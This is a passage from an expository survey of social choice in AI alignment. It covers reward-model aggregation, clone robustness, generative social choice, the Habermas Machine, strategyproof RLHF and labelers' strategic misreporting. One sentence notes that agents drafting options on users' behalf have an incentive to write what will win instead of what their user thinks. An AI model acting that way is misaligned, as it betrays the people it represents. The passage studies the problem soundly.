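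Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the remaining ratings to measure welfare. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Averaging ratings assumes that one taster's 8 means the same as another's, so the comparability problem also affects this test.

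Serving groups separately avoids some comparisons. If two groups can have different coffees, nobody needs to know whose pleasure is greater. This doesn't help when everybody must live with the same decision.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues instead make average utility recoverable by assuming that people's disagreements are symmetric: for any way in which some people's utilities depart from the average, equally many people's utilities depart in the opposite way. A majority then prefers a to b exactly when a has the higher average utility.

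The sign estimator fits scores by minimising the number of recorded choices the model gets wrong, regardless of the size of the errors. Under symmetry and with enough data, this ranks options by average utility, though it doesn't recover the gaps between them. Even under these conditions, the ordinary logistic loss can rank them incorrectly. However, the sign estimator learns more slowly. In linear models, its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

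In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The test didn't impose symmetry, which suggests that the method tolerates some departure from it.

The estimator can fail when preferences depart further from symmetry. In the example where 70 per cent gain 1 unit and 30 per cent lose 10, it also ranks the harmful option higher, because 51 per cent of choices favour that option. The Pell Grant example is asymmetric too, since a few students gain a lot and many lose a little. The symmetry assumption can be partly tested. If it holds, majority preference follows a single ranking of the options by their averages, so a genuine majority cycle in the data would refute it.

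### What richer data recover

Asking each person more than one question can reveal some of what single comparisons hide. Suppose everyone in the three populations above answers the same question twice, with independent noise. A person's two answers will match half the time in the indifferent population and 70 per cent of the time in the other two.

It takes three answers from each respondent to tell those two populations apart. If a third of people strongly favour option a, 30.2 per cent of respondents choose it all three times and 25.5 per cent never do. If a third strongly oppose it, these figures are reversed. Real people may remember their earlier answers, which would make the repetitions less informative.

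Asking people to compare different pairs can work better than repeating the same pair. Halpern and colleagues study models in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, so an answer about one pair is evidence about others. Under further mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of voter types in the population.

They also report that asking people to pick the best of three options makes a similar model almost completely identifiable, again under structural conditions. For example, three-way choices would distinguish the two tied electorates that pairwise data can't. Nobody would pick B in the electorate split between A > B > C and C > B > A, but half would in the one split between B > A > C and C > A > B.

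Knowing the distribution of preferences also lets a developer pursue goals other than the highest average. Suppose one answer gives everyone 2 units of utility, while another gives half of people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first answer. Taking one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second. Nash welfare needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every answer's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. But it does need a zero point for each person, which comparisons between answers don't provide.

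### What more data cannot settle

Richer data can solve the identification problem but not the comparability problem. Even with unlimited answers from every person, a developer could learn only the product of βᵢ and uᵢ. The developer would know exactly how reliably Erin and Femi choose, but not whether Erin benefits more or just reads more carefully, so the common unit used in preference learning is an assumption.

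Harsanyi suggests how evidence might help us compare utility between people. He imagines a single function that takes a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics and returns their utility. A reward model that takes a description of the user as input has a similar form. But if developers fit it only to choices, it learns how reliably different kinds of people choose. Measuring how much people benefit would require other evidence, such as what happened to users after they followed the advice they received.

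A developer can also defend a common unit as a fairness rule that limits each person's influence, without claiming that it measures benefit. This is reasonable, and it is also the usual argument for giving everyone one vote. But the developer can then no longer claim that the trained model maximises people's average welfare.

Sen's idea of partial comparability suggests a practical check on how much people's units would have to differ to change the decision. In the population where a third favour an option by 3 and the rest oppose it by 0.98, the option has the higher total unless an opponent's unit is worth more than about 1.5 of a supporter's. Differences in attention alone could be that large. Where 70 per cent gain 1 unit and 30 per cent lose 10, the units would have to differ by a factor of more than 4.3 to reverse the decision, so the case against that option is much stronger.

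## Options that are generated instead of listed

In a classical vote, people choose from a short list of options written in advance. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, British voters could choose only between staying in the European Union and leaving it. As Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice*, nobody could vote for an arrangement in between, however popular it might have been. A language model can write such options on demand and in any number, but most will never reach a voter, and many will be nearly identical.

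### Clones

In voting theory, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if adding a clone never changes the result, except perhaps for which clone wins. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this condition in 1987. The Borda rule does not meet it. In the colour example, all five voters rank red and green next to each other, so green is formally a clone of red, and adding it makes red beat blue.

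Copies of a losing option can also determine which of two other options wins. Suppose ten people rank three descriptions of Paris, one each about romance, art and food.

- Six rank them romance, art, food.
- Three rank them art, food, romance.
- One ranks them food, romance, art.

Romance wins under Borda with 13 points to art's 12 and food's 5, and six of the ten people like it best. Adding a second food description that everyone ranks next to the first gives romance 6 more points and art 9 more, because six people prefer romance to the new description and nine prefer art to it. Art then wins by 21 to 19, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

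Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few themes and styles, so the same answer appears in many versions that differ in phrasing, order or length. The number of versions depends on how developers sample and filter the answers, and is weak evidence of what people want. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to find.

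In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) adapt Tideman's condition to reward models. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an option within ε of an existing one

- gives the two options scores within δ of each other, and
- changes no existing option's score by more than δ.

This condition is stricter than the classical one because it covers every score, not just the winner. It applies when the data reflect the population's true pairwise shares, since otherwise a new option might bring useful new judgments. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the ordinary logistic loss does not meet the condition, even with a penalty on large scores.

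Adding an exact clone of one option doesn't change the probabilities that maximal lotteries give the other options, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding an approximate clone can. Suppose people split evenly between a and b, and a lottery gives each a probability of one half. If we add a slight rewording of a that one more voter prefers to b, b's probability drops to zero.

### A loss that discounts copies

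Procaccia and colleagues fix the problem by giving each option a in the data a weight w(a). They treat texts as points in a space and set w(a) to the share of the space that lies closer to a than to any other option in the data. The weights add up to 1. The training loss becomes

−Σ w(a)·w(b)·p(a,b)·log σ(s(a) − s(b)) + (λ/2)·Σ w(a)·s(a)²,

where p(a,b) is the share of people who prefer a to b, s is the score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the options are spread evenly, this is equivalent to the ordinary loss.

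In their illustration, the space is a unit square and the options are three of its corners. (0, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375 each, and (1, 0) has 0.25. A near-copy added at (0.9, 1) takes most of the weight of (1, 1). Together the two have 0.42, while (0, 0) drops only to 0.34 and (1, 0) to 0.24.

The weighted loss ranks options by a Borda count in which a win over option b counts in proportion to w(b). In the Paris example, if the two food descriptions split the weight that one had before, a win over either one counts half as much, and romance again leads 13 to 12. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is robust to approximate clones if nobody's preferences change much between nearby options.

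Procaccia and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-copies of descriptions. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly moved. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, and they draw no conclusion about how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

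The quality of the weights depends on the space and the distance measure, both of which somebody has to choose. The method removes the influence of copying, but it also gives a large weight to an eccentric answer with no neighbours, even if the region around it is empty because nobody would sensibly write anything there.

### Similar wording and similar support

Developers usually measure the distance between texts by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. But two statements about the same thing, in nearly the same words, can appeal to people with opposing views.

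*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) describes a participant who wrote that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model gave this statement a similarity of 0.87 to a version that replaced "legal" with "illegal" and "no place" with "a place", but only 0.82 to a differently worded statement of the same view. The similarity score is an equally weighted sum of a part due to stance and a part due to wording and style.

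This is easy to miss in real consultations, because people who agree often use similar words. In several consultations, participants approved of the fifth of statements most similar to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar fifth. To separate stance from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 875 participants' statements twice, once keeping the view but changing the words, and once keeping the words but changing the view. They then trained embedding models on similar rewrites of invented opinions. The table shows how often each model placed the preferred statement closer to the participant's own.

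| Embedding model | Real votes, before | Real votes, after | Rewrites, before | Rewrites, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Before training, BGE-large ranked the reversed opinion higher more than nine times in ten. Its gains on rewrites were large partly because the training and test rewrites came from the same prompt. The gains on real votes, which are more informative, were only 1 to 3 points. Votes on the topic itself help much more. A linear adjustment of sentence-T5-XL, fitted separately to the votes in each consultation, reached 77.6 per cent on real votes and needed about 50 labelled comparisons to overtake the general training.

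This is a serious problem for clone-robust training. With a standard embedding, the weighted loss could treat "legal" and "illegal" as near-copies and make them share one weight. The theorem also wouldn't apply, because it assumes that people feel similarly about texts that are close in the embedding. Blair and colleagues advise against using even their improved embeddings for binding decisions.

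### Drafting a representative set of statements

Removing the effect of copies doesn't produce good options in the first place. Fish and colleagues propose generative social choice, in which a language model writes the options and an algorithm decides what to ask it for. Their aim is a short list of k statements that represents n participants in proportion to their numbers. The statements may contradict one another. The algorithm uses two kinds of query:

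- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement and predicts how highly the person would rate it.
- A generative query takes a group S and a number r and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

If r equals the size of the group, the generative query searches for an option that even the least satisfied member can accept. If r is 1, the option only has to please one person.

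With 100 participants and five statements, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Ask for the statement with the highest possible 20th-highest rating among everyone who remains.
2. Predict each remaining person's rating of it, assign it to the 20 who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies balanced justified representation. This means people can be assigned to statements, with equal numbers for each statement, so that no group of n/k people has a shared complaint. A group has a shared complaint if all its members rate their assigned statements below some level but would all rate the same statement at that level or higher.

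To see why the algorithm guarantees this, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5, but each was assigned a statement they rate below 5. Just before the algorithm first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so its query must have returned a statement at least as good as the one they would all rate at least 5. All 20 people assigned to the returned statement therefore rate it at least 5, including the person set aside, which contradicts the assumption.

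In a large consultation, everyone's opinions won't fit into one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query can cover at most an eighth of the participants, any method may need exponentially many queries. But their worst cases involve unrealistically chaotic preferences. When preferences have some structure, for instance when opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, it is enough to query a random sample, whose size doesn't depend on the number of participants.

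Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy with 100 American residents and GPT-4o. The predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o was bad at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers grouped people with a clustering algorithm, had the model write statements for each group, and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings. Three of the five final statements were pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship.

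A fresh sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o instead wrote five statements from a single prompt containing all the original responses, 78 people gave their statement one of those two ratings. The researchers also looked for shared complaints, using each list's statements as alternatives to the other's. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the algorithm's list and nine for the single prompt's, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the language model and the favourable assignment, and only a little from the algorithm.

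### Word limits and imperfect queries

In a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice* that shares its title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements, so a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, giving both views equal space would misrepresent the group.

The guarantee also allows for errors. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most β points. Suppose also that the generative query finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the best possible support, at a rating up to δ points lower than requested, and effectively considers only statements up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. The guarantee then rules out shared complaints only from groups that are at least 1/(γμ) times the normal size and whose members would each gain more than 2β + δ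 points. A proof shows that the second figure can't be improved and that the first is close to the best possible.

With β and δ at 1 point and γ and μ at 0.8, a group would need to be 1.56 times the normal size and gain more than 3 points per member, half the length of the scale used in the abortion study. The guarantee is weak for current use because β is the largest error, and even the average error in that study was 0.93. In simulations, though, the method did much better than its worst case.

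Boehmer and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and a consultation about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE had the highest average satisfaction in all four, between 3.39 and 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6. However, the ratings came from a different GPT-4o prompt, not from participants, and they correlated only weakly with PROSE's own predictions. On reviews of an obesity drug, a prompt that gave GPT-4o the topic but none of the reviews scored 3.15 to PROSE's 3.39, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Either GPT-4o could already predict well what patients say, or the simulated patients resembled its predictions more than they resembled the reviewers.

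### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system mediates a discussion, and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the voting works.

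1. Participants write down their opinions.
2. A fine-tuned language model uses them to write 16 draft statements for the group.
3. A learned preference model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method picks a winner.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 gives four winning drafts.
5. The participants rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.

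Participants then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it.

The Schulze method compares options through chains of majority victories. A chain is as strong as its narrowest victory, and x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. In the earlier cycle with 100 voters, A beats B with 55 votes, B beats C with 60 and C beats A with 65. B's chain to A through C has strength 60, and A's direct victory over B has strength 55, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 60 to 55, so B wins.

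The study by Tessler and colleagues had 5,734 participants, and small groups in the UK discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the mediated discussion, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

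Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method follows majorities and so guarantees minorities nothing. Suppose the model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and 51 per cent of the group slightly prefer the insulting one. The Schulze method is independent of clones, so it treats the 99 as a single option and the insulting one wins. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the final statements, but this was an average across groups. They measured this influence with text embeddings, which may partly have picked up the minority's wording rather than its views, given what Blair and colleagues found.

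Chooi and colleagues would instead choose from the proportional veto core, an idea from Hervé Moulin's work in the early 1980s. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if the statements that all its members prefer to it make up more than 1 − t + ε of the model's output. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. With ε close to zero, a minority of 2 per cent can block the insult, because the neutral statements make up 99 per cent of the output.

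One way to find such a statement is to draw many drafts, then repeatedly pick a random person and remove that person's least favourite draft until one is left. The amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it is large. For ε = 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts, and the first person would have to pick a least favourite from all of them. No method can do much better in the worst case. In practice a model would have to predict most of the answers, which brings back the errors of predicted ballots.

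*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. People can rate a statement highly without having listened to one another, and their ratings wouldn't show whether they had.

### Agenda control when a model drafts the options

Agenda control is the power to decide which options people vote on, and in what order. In the cycle above, a chairperson who holds two successive pairwise votes can make any option win. To make C win, the chairperson first puts A against B, and then puts the winner, A, against C. Order matters less when people rank all the drafts at once, but the choice of drafts can matter even more.

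The most obvious risk is omission. No voting rule can select a statement that the model never writes, even if 90 per cent of the group would prefer it. This could happen unintentionally, since training on human feedback narrows a model's output. In simulations, Chooi and colleagues found that statements written directly by a language model were usually hard to block, but much easier to block when the model was poorly matched to the population.

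How often the model writes each statement also matters if the rule uses that frequency. Suppose half the voters prefer one statement and half prefer another. If the model writes the first statement 60 per cent of the time and ε is 0.05, the first statement's supporters can block the second, but the second's supporters cannot block the first. If the model wrote the second statement 60 per cent of the time instead, the result would be reversed.

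This conflicts with the case for clone robustness, although Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang worked on both projects. Clone robustness treats the number of copies as an accident to correct for, while this approach uses it to decide how much blocking power a coalition deserves. The two can be reconciled if somebody has deliberately chosen the distribution and can defend it as fair; otherwise, the number of copies only reflects how the software works. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model before its post-training, since post-training seems to make models less politically moderate, or having a model answer from the perspective of randomly chosen voters.

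Drawing more drafts helps only with statements that the model sometimes generates. At least a fraction ε of its output is in the core, so with ε = 0.1, 16 independent drafts include one in the core at least 81 per cent of the time, and 29 drafts do so at least 95 per cent of the time. But the core is defined relative to the model's output, so a position that never appears in that output can't win, and its supporters can't use it to block anything else.

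Another approach is to let agents write the options, as on Habermolt, the site where agents represent absent users. This spreads authorship, but each agent has a reason to write what will win instead of what its user thinks. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. No method was best at both representing the opinions and giving a policymaker something to act on.

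Fish and colleagues suggest having the participants check the model's list by voting on one another's statements as well as the list. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a group with a shared complaint. This makes the result no worse than an ordinary vote on the participants' own statements, however badly the model performs. But it requires many more real votes, and it can reveal a missing option only if a participant has written it down.

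## Strategic reporting to a learned model

The methods described so far assume that people answer honestly. But people who know that their answers will train a model have a reason to consider how those answers will affect it. Although the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting, it doesn't apply directly to learned models. Labelers submit comparisons, not a ranking of the possible outcomes. The outcome is a model that may answer millions of later questions, so one dishonest report can benefit the labeler many times. The theorem also assumes that voters may rank the outcomes in any order, whereas preferences over models usually have some structure. For example, someone who wants short answers will tend to prefer whichever model gives shorter ones.

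### When a lie helps the liar

In the colour example, whether a voter gains by lying depends on how the developer uses the fitted scores. Suppose all five voters judge every pair, and the finished model later chooses between the colours in those same pairs with the fitted probabilities. Each colour's predicted wins then equal its wins in the voters' reports. If one of blue's supporters, who prefers red to green, falsely reports the opposite, a fifth of a win moves from red to green, so the lie only hurts that voter.

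Now suppose the developer trains a language model strongly on the same scores, at the setting where it output red 95 per cent of the time and blue 5 per cent. The same lie lowers red's Borda total from 7 to 6, level with blue's. The model then outputs red and blue about equally often, so one false answer has raised blue's share from 5 to about 50 per cent.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of the first case. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model chooses between the same mix of answer pairs as in training. If labelers always pick the answer they prefer, pooled RLHF benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a procedure that draws a random labeler for each question and follows their choice. Nobody can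 gain by lying to that procedure. Majority voting on each question separately is also strategyproof, because a vote on one question can't affect the result of another. The classical theorem doesn't rule out these procedures because each question has only two answers and a person's utility from a model is the sum of their utilities from each question.

A chatbot writes its own answers, and developers usually train it to produce high-scoring ones, so the second case is closer to practice. Following random labelers can also produce poor results. If 90 per cent of people slightly prefer one answer and 10 per cent badly need the other, the first is still chosen nine times in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can be arbitrarily large, though it was limited on their four data sets, which covered kidneys, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

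### Means and medians

Exaggeration is easiest to see with numerical ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes three evaluators rating a response out of 10, one of whom thinks it deserves a 3 while the others think it deserves a 6. The mean is 5 if they all report honestly. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median is 6 in both cases. An evaluator below the median can move it only by reporting a number above it, which pushes the median further from their honest rating. The median is therefore strategyproof if each evaluator only wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

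If the developer keeps using the mean, the other two evaluators can retaliate by reporting 9 each. This brings the mean back to 6, and the first evaluator can't go below 0, so nobody can now gain by changing their report. The outcome is the same as under the median, but the recorded ratings are 0, 9 and 9 when the real opinions are 3, 6 and 6. A developer who used these data to measure disagreement would find a gap of 9 points between the first evaluator and the others, when the real gap is 3.

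Labelers can't inflate ratings in pairwise comparisons, but they can exaggerate a preference by being consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler with a mild preference sometimes picks the other answer, so one who picks their favourite every time appears to have a much stronger preference. This is hardly dishonest, since they do prefer that answer, and most developers would take the consistency as a sign of careful labeling.

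### The damage one labeler can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit separate weights for each labeler and then combine them. In a version of the paper's example, one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. The developer picks the answer with the highest total value.

| Answer | Brevity | Politeness | Total with honest reports | Total if the first labeler feigns a dislike of politeness |
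|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lie changes the winner from A to B and raises the first labeler's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75. It also cancels the second labeler's weight on politeness, so the model no longer values politeness on any prompt, including ones the first labeler never thought about. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group.

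The damage can be far worse. Suppose ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the largest weight anyone can report is 10. Answer A has 0.99 units of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of something an eleventh labeler likes, and 1 unit of a feature nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to give the useless feature a weight of 10, B wins 10 to 9.9, even though B's true total value is about 0.01 and A's is 9.9.

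This example works only if one person can report a preference as strong as ten other people's combined. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent that. But the brevity example would still work after rescaling, with B winning by about 0.53 to 0.50.

### The price of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k labelers can end up with as little as 1/k of the achievable total benefit. In their proof, each answer has its own feature, so a weighted sum of features can produce any ranking of the answers. Gibbard's later theorem on rules that use chance then applies, so every strategyproof method must be a lottery over rules that follow one fixed labeler and rules that only ever consider the same two answers.

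Letting a randomly chosen labeler dictate the answer can greatly reduce its total value to the group. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total, but the dictator picks their own favourite, which is worth 1. This doesn't contradict Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose model chooses only between two given answers.

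Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for making the gain from lying small. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate list of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a margin of error around each list.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, for every combination of lists within those margins.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

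The method assumes that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. If that holds and the weights are exact, only the sign of each median matters, and a labeler can't flip a sign in their favour by exaggerating. In practice, estimation errors can flip a sign, which leaves some incentive to lie. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

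The assumption about features is hard to satisfy, since a chatbot, for example, can't make its answers both as short and as thorough as possible. The data requirements are also large, because one part of the error bound grows in proportion to the number of labelers. With ten times as many labelers, each must supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

The proof that the method approaches the best policy as data accumulate also has a gap. It assumes that the median weight is close to the average, which is false when preferences are lopsided, as in the earlier example where 70 per cent gain a little and 30 per cent lose a lot. The median then matches the preference of the 70 per cent, however many labelers there are, so the method promotes a feature that does more harm than good.

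### Paying for honesty

Charging people for their influence can avoid this trade-off. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share a single fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without payments, a group can usually gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answers.

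Their remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each participant for the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose model X is worth £5,000 more than model Y to one hospital, while Y is worth £3,000 more than X to a second and £1,000 more to a third. X wins because £5,000 exceeds the other two hospitals' combined £4,000, and the first hospital pays the £4,000 they lose. If the second hospital claims that Y is worth £6,000 more to it, Y wins, but that hospital must pay £4,000 for a model worth only £3,000 more to it than X.

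Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, such as one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. A group benefited from overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group when there were no payments, but honesty was the best strategy in every case they tried with payments.

Computing the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, with that group's data left out. Using saved checkpoints from the main run avoids this extra training, but the scheme then no longer strictly guarantees honesty. The scheme suits paying customers better than annotators, whom developers pay. Like any scheme that measures benefit in money, it also gives the rich more influence.

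Other researchers reward accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation service that asks drivers which of two traffic reports is right, later checks their answers against road sensors, and gives more weight to drivers with good records. Drivers then do best by reporting honestly. The accumulated loss, compared with trusting the most accurate driver from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under the median, it grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds, because the most accurate driver never gets full weight. The method depends on checking answers later, which is possible for traffic but not for judgments such as whether an answer was too blunt.

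Peer prediction doesn't need a later check, because it scores each person's answers by how well they help predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that this rewards honesty if participants start from shared beliefs, or if the pool is large and diverse enough. The paper applies the method to language models, not human labelers. Human labelers might also not care enough about the score to answer honestly. For example, an activist who wants to change how a chatbot talks about abortion may gladly give up a small bonus.

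### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

Worst-case theorems don't show how often a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, or how hard it is to find a misreport that works. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured this by training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network acted as one voter and received that voter's utilities and one of six kinds of partial information about the election, such as each candidate's first-choice votes or who beats whom by majority. It then chose a ranking to submit, out of 720 possibilities when there were six candidates.

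The researchers measured how much a voter gained on average over voting honestly, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this gain with that of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot. They tested eight voting rules on three kinds of simulated electorate.

Borda was especially easy to manipulate, even for networks that knew only the majority results. So was Black's rule, which partly relies on Borda. Instant-runoff voting was quite vulnerable to the ideal manipulator but much less so to the networks. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest victory in each majority cycle. When voters preferred candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map of opinion, even the best networks couldn't gain by manipulating either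 rule.

Computer scientists have often relied on computational difficulty to protect elections from manipulation. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Working out how to manipulate it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large election. Neural networks still learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the three kinds of electorate. Worst-case difficulty is therefore weak protection in small elections, where the typical case may be easy.

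A network's failure to learn to manipulate a voting rule is also weak evidence that the rule is safe. These networks were small and general-purpose, and if the other ballots are known, a short program can try all 720 rankings. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 elections for testing whether language models find profitable misreports, but it reports no results for any model. Tests of learned voting rules and auctions have a similar problem. Designers often search for the most profitable misreport, and An and Du warn that a weak search can make a manipulable rule look safe.

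The results for Borda matter for RLHF because an idealised reward model follows that rule. They don't transfer directly, because Holliday and colleagues studied committees in which one voter lies and the rest are honest. One ballot almost never changes the winner of an election with thousands of voters, but every answer slightly changes a fitted score, and a single labeler may supply thousands of answers.

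### Whether prediction removes strategy

Virtual democracy appears to remove strategic voting, because nobody votes on the actual case. For example, a food charity's volunteers answer comparison questions long before anyone knows which donation will arrive or who will need it. They therefore can't switch from a hopeless favourite to an option with a better chance, as voters in an election can.

Voters who report their preferences before the alternatives are known can't target a particular contest, but they can still misreport how much a general feature matters to them. Without knowing anything about future donations, someone from a distant food pantry could claim that travel distance never matters, and the model would ignore distance whenever it voted for them. Averaging voters' weights, as the Moral Machine system does, makes manipulation even easier because a voter with larger weights has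 more influence.

People may also be less tempted to lie when they don't know how others answered. However, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* compares relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security.

The opposing claim is that prediction moves strategic behavior to data collection, where it is harder to detect. This is largely right for labelers. Honest people often contradict themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found, so a few false answers look like ordinary noise. A labeler who exaggerates by answering more consistently than they honestly would may even look like one of the best.

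The organisation that collects the data can also be strategic, even if every labeler is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, give the example of Alice, who tends to judge health answers unsafe, and Bob, who tends to judge political answers unsafe. If Alice reviews politics and Bob reviews health, they label few answers unsafe. Swapping their tasks produces more unsafe labels, although each person does the same amount of work and each answer gets the same number of reviews.

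They simulated this with existing judgments of chatbot conversations. In each test, a collector used the past judgments of 104 people to decide which three conversations each person would review. In one test, steering towards "unsafe" raised the share of new conversations flagged by the trained model from 16 to 72 per cent. In another, with different conversations, the share rose only from 0 to 5 per cent. Steering can therefore work, but its effect is erratic. The collector also had 10,400 past judgments to work from, compared with 312 new ones. An organisation with that many past judgments could train on them directly, which would dilute the steering.

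Checking a model's accuracy won't reliably expose this. In a second experiment, on how hazardous road videos looked, the model's mean squared error was 0.0419 with neutral assignments. Steering the ratings up raised the error to 0.0485. Steering them down raised it only to 0.0424, even though it cut the share of videos flagged as highly hazardous by 9 percentage points. Fixing some assignments in advance, by a rule that ignores past judgments, narrowed the gap between the models steered up and down.

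With a secret ballot, nobody can trace a result to one voter, but a developer who records who judged what can retrain the model without one labeler, or with different assignments, and measure the change. This shows how much influence each labeler and each assignment had, but not whether a labeler lied or sincerely disagreed with everyone else.

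## Who specifies the model

Labelers influence a learned model through their answers, but other people have already chosen the labelers, written the questions and decided how to use the answers. These decisions make up the model's specification, and they can change a result as much as dishonest answers can, even if everyone involved means well.

### Decisions made before anyone answers

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts designers' decisions into three groups: standing (whose views count), measurement (how designers learn those views) and aggregation (how designers combine them). He was responding to proposals that AI systems should learn their ethics from society instead of from their designers. The attractions of these proposals include fairness, since programmers would no longer impose their own values on everybody else, and convenience, since programmers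 would no longer have to think about ethics.

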